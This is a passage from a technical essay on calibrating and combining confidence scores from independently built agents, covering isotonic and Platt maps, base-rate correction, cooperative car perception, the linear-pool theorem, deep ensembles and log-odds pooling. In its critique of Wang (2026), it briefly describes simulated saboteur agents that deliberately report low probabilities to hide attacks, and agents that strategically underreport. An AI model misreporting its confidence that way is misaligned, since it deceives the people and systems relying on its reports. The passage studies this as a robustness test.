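Isotonic regression chooses the bins from the data. It finds the non-decreasing step function with the lowest Brier score on the calibration set. Suppose an agent's answers to five calibration cases, in order of increasing score, are wrong, right, wrong, right and right, which we write as 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. These values decrease once, between the second case and the third. The method averages those two, which gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, and stops because the values no longer decrease.

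This flexibility makes isotonic regression more prone to overfitting than Platt scaling, as *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes. In the example, it gives the two highest scores a probability of 1 based on only two right answers. A log-odds pool would treat that as infinite evidence. Silva Filho and colleagues say that people commonly clip the results away from 0 and 1, but a value clipped to 0.999 still has log-odds of 6.9, enough to outweigh eight agents at 0.7. A more cautious fix is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one to each step, which would turn two out of two into 0.75.

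Isotonic regression assumes that accuracy never falls as scores rise. Where accuracy does fall, the method gives the affected scores the same calibrated value, and the coordinator loses any information the drop contained.

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of calibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing one dataset with one trained model. Smooth maps did better than binning, and general-purpose learning methods such as boosted trees weren't competitive. The comparison used proper scores, which penalize a map for any loss of discrimination. The experiments cover tabular and image data and test models one at a time, so they don't show which map is best for a group of models.

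A map can calibrate an agent's scores well and still make them look much less useful. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) fitted several maps to language models' confidence scores, using 1,000 labelled cases for each concept. Platt scaling and beta calibration, a related method with three parameters, often cut the calibration error from above 0.4 to below 0.03, but they also squeezed the scores close together. The paper treats this as a loss of discriminative power and favours temperature scaling because it preserves the ranking.

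That reasoning is doubtful, because Platt scaling with a positive slope also preserves the ranking. A more likely explanation is that the original scores did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Agent A in the first section was an extreme case, since calibration turned both its 0.9 and its 0.6 into 0.6. A coordinator is better off with two calibrated scores of 0.6 than with two scores whose difference is meaningless.

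### More than two classes

The combination rule determines how much of an agent's output needs calibrating. To follow the most confident agent or take a confidence-weighted vote, the coordinator needs only a calibrated score for each agent's chosen answer. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reduces calibrating this score to the yes-or-no problem of whether the agent's answer is right. The agent's owner fits one two-class map to the top score using all the calibration cases, and the agent's answer never changes.

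Using one calibration map for all answers can hide differences between them. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time when it answers "car" with a score of 0.7, but only 50% of the time when it answers "bicycle" with the same score. If it gives the two answers equally often, the score of 0.7 is calibrated overall but too low for "car" and too high for "bicycle". *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) therefore also takes the predicted class into account, which requires enough calibration cases for each class.

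Linear and log-odds pools need a probability for every class. One option is to fit a separate two-class map for each class against all the others and then rescale the results to add up to 1. With 25,000 calibration images and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each map has only 25 positive cases to learn from. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* found that the separate maps can also change which class gets the highest probability, often making the agent less accurate. The rescaling can undo the calibration even if every map is well calibrated.

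Another option is to adjust all the classes together. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, while matrix scaling lets every class's score affect every other's. With k classes, vector scaling has 2k parameters and matrix scaling has k(k + 1), which for ImageNet's 1,000 classes is 2,000 and just over a million. Matrix scaling fitted to 25,000 images would largely fit noise in that sample. Structured matrix scaling, proposed by Berta and colleagues in 2025, starts from a single temperature and penalises departures from it. The penalty weakens as the calibration set grows, so the map stays simple when data are scarce.

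### Correcting for a different base rate

A map fitted in one place gives scores that are right for the base rate there. Suppose half the cases in the calibration set are positive, and an agent gives a new case a score of 0.8. If the agent is now working where only a tenth of cases are positive, 0.8 is far too high. With π for the old base rate and π′ for the new one, the correction is

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(π′/(1 − π′)) − ln(π/(1 − π)).

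A score of 0.8 has log-odds of 1.39. The new base rate of 10% has log-odds of −2.20 and the old one of 50% has log-odds of 0, so the adjusted log-odds are −0.81, or a probability of about 0.31. The calculation is simpler in odds, where the score is 4 to 1 and the change in base rate divides it by nine. With more than two classes, the owner multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescales them to add up to 1.

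For a calibrated agent, π is the base rate in the calibration set, even if the training data had a different one, because the calibration map fits the scores to frequencies in the calibration set. The owner must calibrate before shifting the base rate. If the agent is overconfident and its 0.8 should have been 0.7, the owner should apply the shift to 0.7, which gives 0.21.

The formula assumes that only the mix of classes has changed, and that positive and negative cases each look the same as before. If a clinic sees fewer sick patients and their illness is also milder, adjusting for the new base rate won't fully correct the scores. Using the formula also requires knowing or estimating the new base rate.

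When a coordinator adds log-odds, it must count the base rate only once. Suppose two agents with independent evidence both arrive at 0.31 after the correction. Each score already includes the low base rate, so adding their log-odds counts it twice and gives 0.16. Removing one copy gives the correct answer, 0.64. Agents can avoid this problem by subtracting the log-odds of the base rate from their own log-odds and sharing the result, a log-likelihood ratio that measures only the strength of the evidence. The coordinator then sums these ratios and adds the log-odds of the base rate once.

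### Early examples from biometrics

Biometric fields such as speaker recognition had to combine scores from separately built systems long before language models. Some of these systems produce log-likelihood ratios, while others produce probabilities or distances. About two decades ago, in *How Do Correlation and Variance of Base-Experts Affect Fusion in Biometric Authentication*, Poh and Bengio studied pairs drawn from five systems (three for faces and two for voices) from four institutions. They rescaled each system's scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then averaged the scores in each pair.

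Rescaling stops a system from dominating merely because its numbers are larger, but it doesn't turn scores into probabilities. A score two standard deviations above the mean might be almost conclusive evidence of identity from a good system but weak evidence from a poor one. Poh and Bengio found that combining systems of unequal quality didn't always help, and that positive correlation between systems reduced the benefit.

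### Cars with different detectors

Xu and colleagues provide an early test of separate calibration in a group of agents. Their cars detect other vehicles with laser scanners, and each car sends nearby cars boxes marking the vehicles' estimated positions, with a confidence score for each box. The receiving car often gets several overlapping boxes for one vehicle. The standard way to merge them, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it. This method follows the most confident agent for each vehicle, so boxes from an overconfident detector can replace better ones from other cars.

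To prevent this, each manufacturer runs its detector on a public dataset, fits a Kumaraswamy map and stores the map in its cars. Other manufacturers see only the boxes and the calibrated scores. The paper also introduces a way to merge boxes that adds up the scores of overlapping boxes, weighted by the amount of overlap, so several overlapping boxes can outrank a single box with a higher score.

The test used OPV2V, a simulated driving dataset with 73 scenes and two to seven connected cars in each. The table gives average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the real vehicles and reports fewer false ones. A box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least 70% of the area or volume the two cover together. "Late fusion" means the cars share boxes, and "intermediate fusion" means they share features, the internal numbers a network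 computes before it produces boxes.

| Method | Identical detectors | Same design, different parameters | Different designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fusion | 0.602 | 0.602 | 0.602 |
| Intermediate fusion, uncalibrated | 0.815 | 0.677 | 0.571 |
| Late fusion, uncalibrated | 0.781 | 0.691 | 0.723 |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 0.813 | 0.750 | 0.784 |

When the agents' models had different designs, sharing features worked worse than not cooperating at all. Sharing bounding boxes still helped, and the new method recovered much of the performance lost to the mismatch.

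Most of the improvement came from calibration. When Xu and colleagues added calibration but kept the old merging rule, average precision rose from 0.691 to 0.734 in the first mixed group and from 0.723 to 0.776 in the second. The new merging rule added another 0.016 and 0.008.

Some of the calibration gain may not come from putting the detectors on a common scale. The full method also gained 0.032 with identical detectors, which have no mismatch to correct. Xu and colleagues credit that gain to the new merging rule and to a filter that removes boxes with low calibrated scores. The filter could also have helped the mixed groups, and their results don't separate its effect from the effect of making the scores comparable.

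The group with different parameters is also a weak test of independent training, because the other cars used the same network saved at a different point in its training. The group with different designs, PointPillars in one car and SECOND in the others, is closer to what manufacturers would face. The paper doesn't say which labelled cases the researchers used to fit the maps. If they came from OPV2V, the test doesn't show whether a map fitted to public recordings would work on other roads and with other sensors.

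### Cooperative perception since 2022

Much of the later research focuses on making features compatible instead, because features carry more information than boxes. *An Extensible Framework for Open Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception* (2024), which introduced HEAL, trains the model in each new type of car to produce features that fit a shared format. *STAMP* (2025) gives each car a small adapter that converts its features to a common format and another that converts them back. According to *HeteroPROMPT* (2026), retraining for each new type of sensor takes a lot of resources and requires access to the joining car's model, while converters can add delay.

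Features can be incompatible even between networks of the same design. Song, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *HyDRA*, trained such networks separately on the same data. On V2X-Real, a dataset recorded on real roads, combining all the cars' features gave an average precision of 0.238, slightly less than the 0.245 from sharing boxes. These networks were also trained to work alone, unlike networks trained together, so separate training may not be the only cause of this result. HyDRA checks whether the receiving car can turn another car's features into roughly the boxes that the other car reported. If it can't, HyDRA uses the boxes instead. In a group of cars with mixed network designs, this gave an average precision of 0.335, compared with 0.232 when all the cars shared only boxes.

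Boxes and their scores therefore remain useful when features don't match. In *Adaptation-Free Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception with Unseen Agent Configurations* (Bae and Ahn, 2026), each car sends at most 20 boxes (120 bytes) per frame, and the receiving car converts them into its own features. With types of car absent from training, average precision was 36% higher than with the best earlier method. Sending more than 20 boxes made detection worse, probably because the extra boxes had low confidence. The receiving car is trained on scores from one kind of detector but then receives them from others, so calibrating each detector first would be a natural addition.

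Other recent methods also depend on what the scores mean. *CoSDH* (2025) discards boxes from other cars if their confidence is below a fixed threshold, so it would keep too many boxes from an overconfident detector and lose good ones from an underconfident one. *CoRA* (2025) adjusts confidence before merging boxes, but it uses a learned network to adjust the two branches of a single system rather than calibrating detectors from separately built cars.

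Research on ordinary image detectors supports the basic finding of Xu and colleagues. MoCaE calibrates several different detectors before combining them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that in the MoCaE experiments, combining uncalibrated detectors brought no improvement and could even hurt performance. With calibration, combining them raised average precision by up to 2.5 points, according to *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025).

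Calibration can't fix every problem with shared boxes. ETSI and SAE standards already let cars exchange the position, speed and size of objects. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2026) found that combining these messages with a car's own sensor data can create "ghost" objects, even when the messages are accurate.

### What separate calibration assumes

The agents must use the same label definitions. If one manufacturer counts a parked trailer as a vehicle and another doesn't, both detectors can be perfectly calibrated against their own labels, yet a score of 0.9 for "vehicle" will mean different things. No remapping of the scores will reveal this mismatch.

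The calibration set must also represent the cases the agent will encounter. A public driving dataset comes from particular cities and sensors, and a detector may be more or less accurate with its own car's scanner. Some agents may also have trained on the public data. Such an agent would do unusually well on the calibration set and get a map that leaves it overconfident on new data. Its scores would then again differ in meaning from those of the other agents, even though every owner had followed the procedure.

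Finally, once the owner freezes the map, it stays calibrated only if conditions stay the same. If fog cuts one detector's accuracy from 90% to 60% without lowering its scores, the map will still output 0.9. A base-rate correction won't help, because the share of vehicles on the road hasn't changed. The owner would need newly labelled cases or a way to update the map as outcomes arrive. Even if conditions never change, the coordinator may need to fit another map after pooling, because an average of calibrated probabilities is generally not calibrated.

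## Why averaging calibrated probabilities gives an uncalibrated result

Even if every owner has calibrated its agent perfectly and nothing has changed since, a coordinator who averages the agents' probabilities will get a miscalibrated result. The average is underconfident, meaning that it is too close to the base rate.

The problem appears with just two agents. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a disease, and each agent judges every patient from its own test. Each agent correctly classifies 80% of the sick patients and 80% of the healthy ones. It reports the probability of disease as either 0.8 or 0.2, so it is perfectly calibrated. Among patients with the same true condition, the two agents' errors are independent.

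When both agents report 0.8, the average is also 0.8. But they both report 0.8 for 64% of sick patients and only 4% of healthy ones. The two groups are the same size, so 94% of patients with this pair of reports are sick (64 out of every 68).

| Reports | Share of patients | Average | Share who are sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 34% | 0.8 | 94% |
| One 0.8, one 0.2 | 32% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Both 0.2 | 34% | 0.2 | 6% |

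An agent's report of 0.8 allows for evidence it doesn't have. If a second agent has some of that evidence and also reports 0.8, the combined probability should be higher than 0.8. Averaging still gives 0.8, because an average can't exceed its highest input.

### The theorem and a short proof

Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010 that, for yes-or-no events, any weighted average of calibrated probabilities is uncalibrated unless the agents always agree. The weights must be positive and add up to 1. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extended the theorem to forecasts of any numerical quantity.

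For two agents and equal weights, the proof takes a few lines. Let p₁ and p₂ be the agents' probabilities, and let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Calibration means that E[Y | pᵢ] = pᵢ. It follows that each agent's mean probability equals the base rate, and that E[pᵢY] = E[pᵢ²]. Subtracting the square of the base rate from both sides gives

Cov(pᵢ, Y) = Var(pᵢ).

The slope of a straight line fitted to Y against a score is their covariance divided by the score's variance. For a calibrated score, the covariance equals the variance, so the slope is 1. This means that when the score is 0.1 higher, the event is 10 percentage points more frequent.

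Now let m be the average of p₁ and p₂. Its covariance with Y is the average of the two agents' covariances:

Cov(m, Y) = ½(Var(p₁) + Var(p₂)).

Its variance is smaller than that, because disagreements partly cancel out:

Var(m) = ½(Var(p₁) + Var(p₂)) − ¼Var(p₁ − p₂).

The slope of Y on m is the covariance divided by this smaller variance, so it is greater than 1 whenever p₁ − p₂ varies. Both agents have the same mean, so the difference can be constant only if it is zero, and the slope is 1 only if the agents always report the same number. A slope above 1 means that the true frequency moves away from the base rate faster than the average does, so the average is underconfident.

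In the clinic, each agent's probabilities have a variance of 0.09, and the difference between the two agents' probabilities has a variance of 0.115. The average then has a variance of 0.061, so the slope is 0.09/0.061, or about 1.47. This matches the table, where the share of sick patients rises by 44 percentage points as the average rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

The proof doesn't assume that the agents' errors are independent, but the size of the distortion depends on how similar the agents are. If n calibrated agents have equally variable scores, and every pair of scores has correlation r, the same algebra gives a slope of

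n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The two agents in the clinic have a correlation of 0.36. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 would give a slope of 1.67, while five near-copies with a correlation of 0.97 would give a slope of only 1.02. Averaging therefore distorts the probabilities most when the agents are diverse, which is also when combining them is most useful.

For numerical quantities, the same effect makes the forecast range too wide. Gneiting and Ranjan simulated three calibrated forecasters who shared one clue and each had one private clue. The average of their forecasts had a typical standard deviation of 1.94, compared with 1.57 for a corrected version that was close to calibrated. Averaging still had a lower log loss than the best single forecaster (1.92 compared with 1.99), and the correction lowered it to 1.89.

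### Disagreement improves the score and worsens the calibration

An average can be uncalibrated and still be a better forecast than its inputs. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, works out the size of both effects for the Brier score and a wider family of proper scores. For two agents with equal weights, the average's Brier score on any case is the mean of the agents' scores minus

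D = ¼(p₁ − p₂)².

This holds for any outcome, so the average's score is never worse than the agents' mean score, and the improvement is largest when the agents disagree most.

Averaging calibrated probabilities makes the result a less accurate guide to its own performance. Anyone who takes a probability p at face value expects a Brier score of p(1 − p). This expectation is correct on average for a calibrated agent, but for a linear pool of calibrated agents it is too high by twice the average of D.

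Each agent in the clinic has a Brier score of 0.16, and the average of D is 0.029, so the pool scores 0.16 − 0.029 = 0.131, which is better than either agent. If the pool's probabilities were calibrated, we would expect a much worse score of 0.189.

These gains help to explain why people keep averaging. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research in which simple averages often beat elaborate weighting schemes that should in theory be better. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equal-weight average came third on yearly data. But most of this research concerns forecasts of a single number, such as next year's sales, so it doesn't show that averaged probabilities are safe to compare with a threshold.

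### Recalibrating after pooling

The simplest fix is to average the agents' outputs and then fit a calibration map to the average. This requires joint data, meaning labelled cases for which the coordinator has recorded every agent's output. The coordinator can then treat the average as the score of one new agent and apply any of the maps from the previous section.

Ranjan and Gneiting designed a map for this purpose, the beta-transformed linear pool:

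P = B(w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ; α, β).

Here B is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, a flexible curve that rises from 0 to 1. With α = β = 1 it leaves the average unchanged. When α and β are equal and above 1, it is S-shaped and pushes probabilities away from 0.5. With α = β = 3, for example, an average of m becomes

10m³ − 15m⁴ + 6m⁵,

which turns 0.8 into 0.942, almost exactly the true 0.941 in the clinic. The coordinator fits the weights, α and β together by minimising log loss on joint data.

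A single temperature fitted after pooling has a similar effect. In the clinic, T = 0.5 doubles the log-odds of the average, raising it from 0.8 to 0.941.

Temperature scaling works well there because the base rate is one half. It always moves probabilities away from 0.5 or towards it, whereas averaging pulls them towards the base rate. Suppose only 10% of patients are sick, and two agents with conditionally independent evidence both report 0.3. Both reports are above the base rate, so each reflects evidence of disease, and together they justify a probability of 0.62. A temperature of 0.5 would instead lower the average from 0.3 to 0.16. No temperature can give the right answer, because even a very high one only raises 0.3 towards 0.5. Platt scaling on the log-odds can give 0.62, with a slope of 2 and an offset of 2.2, because the offset accounts for the base rate. The beta transform can make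 a similar adjustment when α and β are unequal.

Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because two reports of 0.8 still combine to 0.8 as long as the weights add up to 1. Unless the agents are copies of each other, the weights have to add up to more than 1, by an amount that depends on how the agents' evidence is related.

The right answer can be even higher than the clinic's 0.94. In an example from Gneiting and Ranjan, the chance of the event depends on the sum of two independent quantities, and each agent sees only one of them. If both quantities have a standard deviation of 1 and both agents report 0.8, the true probability is 0.99. All these agents are calibrated, so checking them one at a time would not reveal which correction the coordinator needs.

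Recalibrating the average can't recover information lost in averaging. Reports of 0.99 and 0.5 have the same average as two reports of 0.745. With conditionally independent evidence and a base rate of one half, the correct probability is 0.99 for the first pair and 0.90 for the second, but any recalibration of the average gives both pairs the same probability. Stacking avoids this by learning from the separate outputs, but it needs more joint data.

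### What happened with ensembles of neural networks

Machine learning researchers encountered the theorem through deep ensembles. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several neural networks, usually of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. Several early studies found that ensembles were better calibrated than single networks, which encouraged the belief that averaging improves calibration in general.

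Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, showed that this depended on the networks being overconfident to begin with. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and compared temperature scaling before averaging with temperature scaling after it.

| | Accuracy | ECE (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks, uncalibrated | 70.8% | 9.8 |
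| Average of uncalibrated networks | 78.4% | 5.9 |
| Single networks, each calibrated | 70.8% | 2.1 |
| Average of calibrated networks | 78.4% | 13.2 |
| Average, then one temperature | 78.4% | 3.4 |

Calibrating each network greatly reduced the calibration error of the individual networks but more than doubled that of the ensemble. Fitting one temperature after averaging gave the ensemble its lowest error.

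Wu and Gales explain the pattern with a short argument. An ensemble's confidence in its answer is the mean of the probabilities that its members assign to that answer. Each member's own confidence is the probability it assigns to its top answer, which is at least as high as the probability it assigns to the ensemble's answer. The ensemble's confidence therefore can't exceed the members' average confidence. If the members' confidence matches their accuracy overall, an ensemble that is more accurate than its members are on average must be underconfident. In Rahaman and Thiery's experiment, the calibrated networks had an accuracy of about 71%, so their ensemble's average confidence couldn't be much above 71%, but its accuracy was 78%.

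The uncalibrated networks were overconfident. Averaging lowered their confidence and raised their accuracy, and both changes offset the overconfidence. An ensemble of overconfident networks can therefore look well calibrated, but only if the members' overconfidence happens to be about as large as the two changes combined. Here, the remaining error of 5.9 points probably came from overcorrection. Rahaman and Thiery report that the best temperature after averaging was below 1 in all their experiments, which means that the averages were underconfident.

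This accidental correction stops working when the training method changes. Mixup, a common technique, trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, and tends to make it underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery used mixup to train networks on only 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes. As they added networks to the ensemble, its Brier score (summed over the ten classes) improved, but its ECE got worse.

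| Networks in the ensemble | 1 | 4 | 8 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.464 | 0.440 | 0.435 | 0.432 |
| ECE (percentage points) | 7.3 | 12.4 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| ECE after pooling and one temperature | – | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

A coordinator who watched only the Brier score would have missed the growing underconfidence. Correcting it took little data, since the main experiments on this dataset used just 50 labelled images to fit the temperature.

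Rahaman and Thiery also applied one shared temperature to every network before averaging, chosen to minimize the ensemble's log loss. This worked about as well as pooling the predictions before calibrating them. The chosen temperature left each network slightly overconfident, so the average was nearly calibrated. The best scores for an agent to contribute to an average are therefore not always the best calibrated on their own.

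Wu and Gales tested four network designs on CIFAR-100. Their reliability diagrams show that calibrated networks gave underconfident ensembles for every design they plotted. Whether temperatures were fitted before or after pooling mattered less than in Rahaman and Thiery's results. For LeNet, an old and simple design, the ensemble's ECE was 11.55% without scaling, 3.24% with a separate temperature for each network and 2.19% with one temperature after pooling. For DenseNet-121, one of the stronger designs, the figures were 1.58%, 1.62% and 1.56%, so calibration made almost no difference. The temperatures fitted before pooling were probably tuned to the ensemble's error rather than to each network's own, which would explain why they did so well.

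One of Wu and Gales's tests comes closer to combining agents from different builders. They built a calibrated ensemble from each of the four designs and took a weighted average of the four ensembles. The average had an ECE of 2.24%, which fell to 1.20% when they fitted a temperature to the combined output. Both errors are small, and almost all the weight was already on the three stronger designs.

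More recent results support calibrating the ensemble as a whole but suggest that the benefit is often modest. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, tested ensembles of four or eight networks on images, molecular graphs, tables and news articles. On CIFAR-10, giving each network its own temperature improved the networks' calibration but worsened the ensemble's. A shared temperature chosen for the ensemble improved its calibration on the images, tables and news articles, but could worsen it on the graphs. The graph dataset had only 4,110 examples, so a shortage of data may have contributed.

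Fredsgaard and Schmidt got a more consistent benefit from stopping training based on the ensemble's performance instead of each network's. The networks then trained for longer, which generally made them worse calibrated individually, but the ensemble became more accurate and its calibration mostly improved. Temperature scaling afterwards gave no significant further improvement.

All these methods need labelled cases that no network trained on, to evaluate the ensemble as a whole. Fredsgaard and Schmidt also tried giving each network its own validation set, which leaves more data for training but rules out any joint evaluation. For early stopping, this consistently performed worst. Separate owners who calibrate on private data have the same problem, since each can check only its own agent and not the average.

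### A disputed claim about correlated beliefs

Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, offers a different explanation for why calibrated agents fail as a group. Wang argues that when agents' beliefs are positively correlated and the event is less likely than not, each agent gets its best Brier score by reporting a lower probability than it believes. Ordinary separate training on overlapping data is supposed to produce this underreporting without any agent intending it. In a simulation with five agents, a correlation of 0.5 and a base rate of 0.3, underreporting raised the share of positive cases that the group missed from 2.8% to 20.3%.

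If this were right, calibrating agents separately would be dangerous in fields such as medicine and network security, where missed cases are costly. But the argument contradicts itself. Let b₁ and b₂ be two agents' beliefs. The paper assumes that the true probability, given both beliefs, is their average:

P(Y = 1 | b₁, b₂) = ½(b₁ + b₂).

From this it derives the best report for the first agent,

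E[Y | b₁] = ½(b₁ + E[b₂ | b₁]),

and states that this differs from b₁. But the paper also defines b₁ as a calibrated belief, which means that E[Y | b₁] = b₁. Both statements can't be true.

The problem is the assumption that the average is the true probability. It implies that a linear pool of calibrated agents is calibrated, which the theorem rules out unless the agents always agree. If they always agree, E[b₂ | b₁] equals b₁ and there is nothing to adjust. If they don't, either the agents aren't calibrated or the average isn't the true probability.

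Even if we grant the assumption, it doesn't lead to systematic underreporting. By the paper's own formula, the first agent should lower its report by

½(b₁ − E[b₂ | b₁]).

The average of E[b₂ | b₁] over all cases is the mean of b₂. The paper assumes that the two agents have the same mean belief, so the adjustment averages zero. Suppose the mean is 0.3 and b₂ is expected to lie half as far from it as b₁. An agent that believes 0.5 should then lower its report by 0.05, to 0.45, and one that believes 0.1 should raise its report by 0.05, to 0.15.

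The formula also misstates the effect of correlation. If the beliefs were independent, E[b₂ | b₁] would always be 0.3, and both adjustments in the example would double. The adjustments shrink as the correlation rises, which contradicts the paper's prediction that correlation causes the problem and makes it worse.

The constant underreporting in the theorem comes from an algebra mistake. When an agent lowers every report by δ, its expected payoff changes by −δ² plus 2δ times the average of

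b(1 − y) − (1 − b)y.

This expression simplifies to b − y, which averages zero for a calibrated agent. That leaves only −δ², so the best δ is zero. The paper simplifies the expression incorrectly, gets an average that isn't zero, and concludes that agents should lower their reports.

The simulation doesn't match the paper's formula either. For five agents in the main setting, the conjectured formula gives a shortfall of about 0.027, but the reported bias is −0.375. That can't be the average shortfall over all cases, which is at most 0.3 because beliefs average 0.3 and reports can't go below zero. The sevenfold increase in missed cases therefore isn't good evidence about calibrated agents.

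As a remedy, Wang proposes a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism from auction theory, which rewards each agent according to how much its report improves the group's decision. Wang says that VCG consistently limits the damage better than the alternatives studied, but the paper's results are mixed. When simulated agents adjusted their reports to one another over 20 rounds at a correlation of 0.2, the number of missed cases rose to 8.4 times the level under honest reporting with VCG and 5.3 times with Brier scoring. Missed cases did not increase at any correlation with a third mechanism, which penalises agents for departing from the consensus.

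The tests on real data are more informative because they use the outputs of trained models instead of assumed strategies. Wang trained five standard classifiers, each on a random 60% of the features, to detect network attacks in two datasets and credit card fraud in a third. The table gives the share of attacks or frauds that each method caught.

| Method | NSL-KDD (attacks) | UNSW-NB15 (attacks) | Credit card fraud |
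|---|---|---|---|
| VCG weights | 99.1% | 95.9% | 83.8% |
| Average under Brier scoring | 99.1% | 95.7% | 83.9% |
| Majority vote | 98.9% | 95.4% | 84.6% |
| Log-odds | 99.0% | 95.8% | 81.5% |
| Best single agent | 99.1% | 96.3% | 84.4% |

The combination methods differ little, and the best single agent does about as well as any of them. If ordinary training made agents underreport as the theory predicts, averaging should have missed far more attacks than VCG. On NSL-KDD, averaging missed 1.0% of attacks and VCG missed 0.9%. Wang acknowledges that accuracy differs little under these conditions and presents robustness as VCG's main advantage.

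A simulation gives some support for that narrower claim. When three out of ten agents always reported low probabilities to hide attacks, VCG weights missed 18% of positive cases, compared with 28% for the median of the reports. VCG bases each agent's weight on its past contribution, so it can learn to ignore a saboteur, while the median treats all agents alike. This supports learning weights from labelled cases, and it doesn't depend on the theorem about correlated beliefs.

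With a group of four standard classifiers and four differently prompted versions of the language model DeepSeek V4-Pro, VCG also missed fewer attacks than the best single classifier (29.6% versus 34.5%), but its false alarm rate was about 11 percentage points higher. Its overall accuracy was 77.3%, below that classifier's 78.9%.

Wang also measured the correlations between the five classifiers' outputs. The pairwise average was almost 0.98 on both sets of network attacks and just under 0.96 on the fraud data. Wang takes these figures as a sign that real systems are even more exposed than the simulated ones. The linear-pool theorem suggests the opposite, because for five calibrated agents with equally variable scores, correlations this high give slopes between 1.02 and 1.04, so their average would be only slightly underconfident. Adding their log-odds would be much riskier, because it would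 count nearly the same evidence five times.

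## Shared information and the limits of calibrated scores

The right way to combine calibrated scores depends on how much the agents' evidence overlaps, which can't be determined from the scores alone. Misjudging the overlap does more harm as agents are added.

### Deriving the log-odds pool

Let π be the base rate of a class, and write b for its log-odds, ln(π/(1 − π)). Agent i sees some evidence, Eᵢ. By Bayes' rule, the evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is when the case belongs to the class than when it doesn't. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If Lᵢ is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the agent's log-odds are

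ℓᵢ = b + Lᵢ.

Now assume that the agents' evidence is independent given the true answer. Among sick patients, one agent's evidence then says nothing about another's, and the same holds among healthy patients. The probability of all the evidence together is the product of the separate probabilities, so the logarithms add up:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = b + L₁ + … + Lₙ.

The coordinator doesn't see Lᵢ but can replace it with ℓᵢ − b, which gives the log-odds pool:

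ln(P/(1 − P)) = ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ − (n − 1)b.

The last term removes the repeated base rates, as in the earlier example of two agents with adjusted scores. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) derives similar corrections for several other models of the agents' evidence. At a base rate of one half, b is zero and the term disappears. At other base rates, leaving it out can cause a large error. Say the base rate is 10%, one agent reports 0.5, and nine others have learned nothing and report 0.1. The formula gives the right answer, 0.5, but adding the ten log-odds without the correction gives a probability of about 1 in 390 million.

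Independence given the true answer is a stricter condition than having separate evidence. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015) describe a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin, and two forecasters estimate the chance that it is the two-headed one. Each sees one flip land heads and reports 2/3. The combined probability is still 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but it is 4/5, the value the log-odds pool gives, if they saw different flips.

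*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) has a similar example with a different answer. Two forecasters predict tomorrow's flip of a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each sees a different earlier flip land heads and again reports 2/3. The log-odds pool gives 4/5, but the right answer is 3/4. Both earlier flips carry information about the coin's bias, so they remain correlated even given tomorrow's result. The right combination of two calibrated reports of 2/3 can therefore be 2/3, 3/4 or 4/5, depending on how the forecasters' evidence is related.

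### Counting the same evidence many times

Suppose the base rate is one half and ten agents all repeat the same signal, which is right 80% of the time. Each agent adds 1.39 to the total log-odds, so the pooled score counts the same evidence ten times.

| Agents repeating the signal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled probability | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| True probability | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

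With ten agents, the pool leads the coordinator to expect about one error in a million such cases, but the actual rate is one in five.

The double counting doesn't change the answer here, because all ten agents favour the same class. It would if an eleventh agent had evidence of its own and favoured the other class with a probability of 0.95. Combined with a single signal of 0.8, that evidence should give the eleventh agent's class a probability of 0.83. The pool counts the signal ten times and gives that class a probability of about 0.00002. Averaging the eleven probabilities gives it 0.27, which is also wrong, because averaging handles repetition correctly only when every agent repeats the same signal.

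*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method that uses Bayes' rule to combine a classifier's probabilities with a person's answer. The method relies on a record of how often the person gives each answer for each true class, and it assumes that the classifier's and the person's answers are independent given that class. Suppose the classifier has extracted everything an image reveals and reports 0.8. A person who has only the same image gives the same answer, and is right 80% of the time on either class. The formula gives 0.94, but the correct figure is still 0.8 because the person has added no information. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the combined prediction becomes increasingly miscalibrated as the classifier approaches the best possible use of its inputs.

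### Weights between adding and averaging

Most groups of agents fall somewhere between these extremes. A single weight w can cover the whole range:

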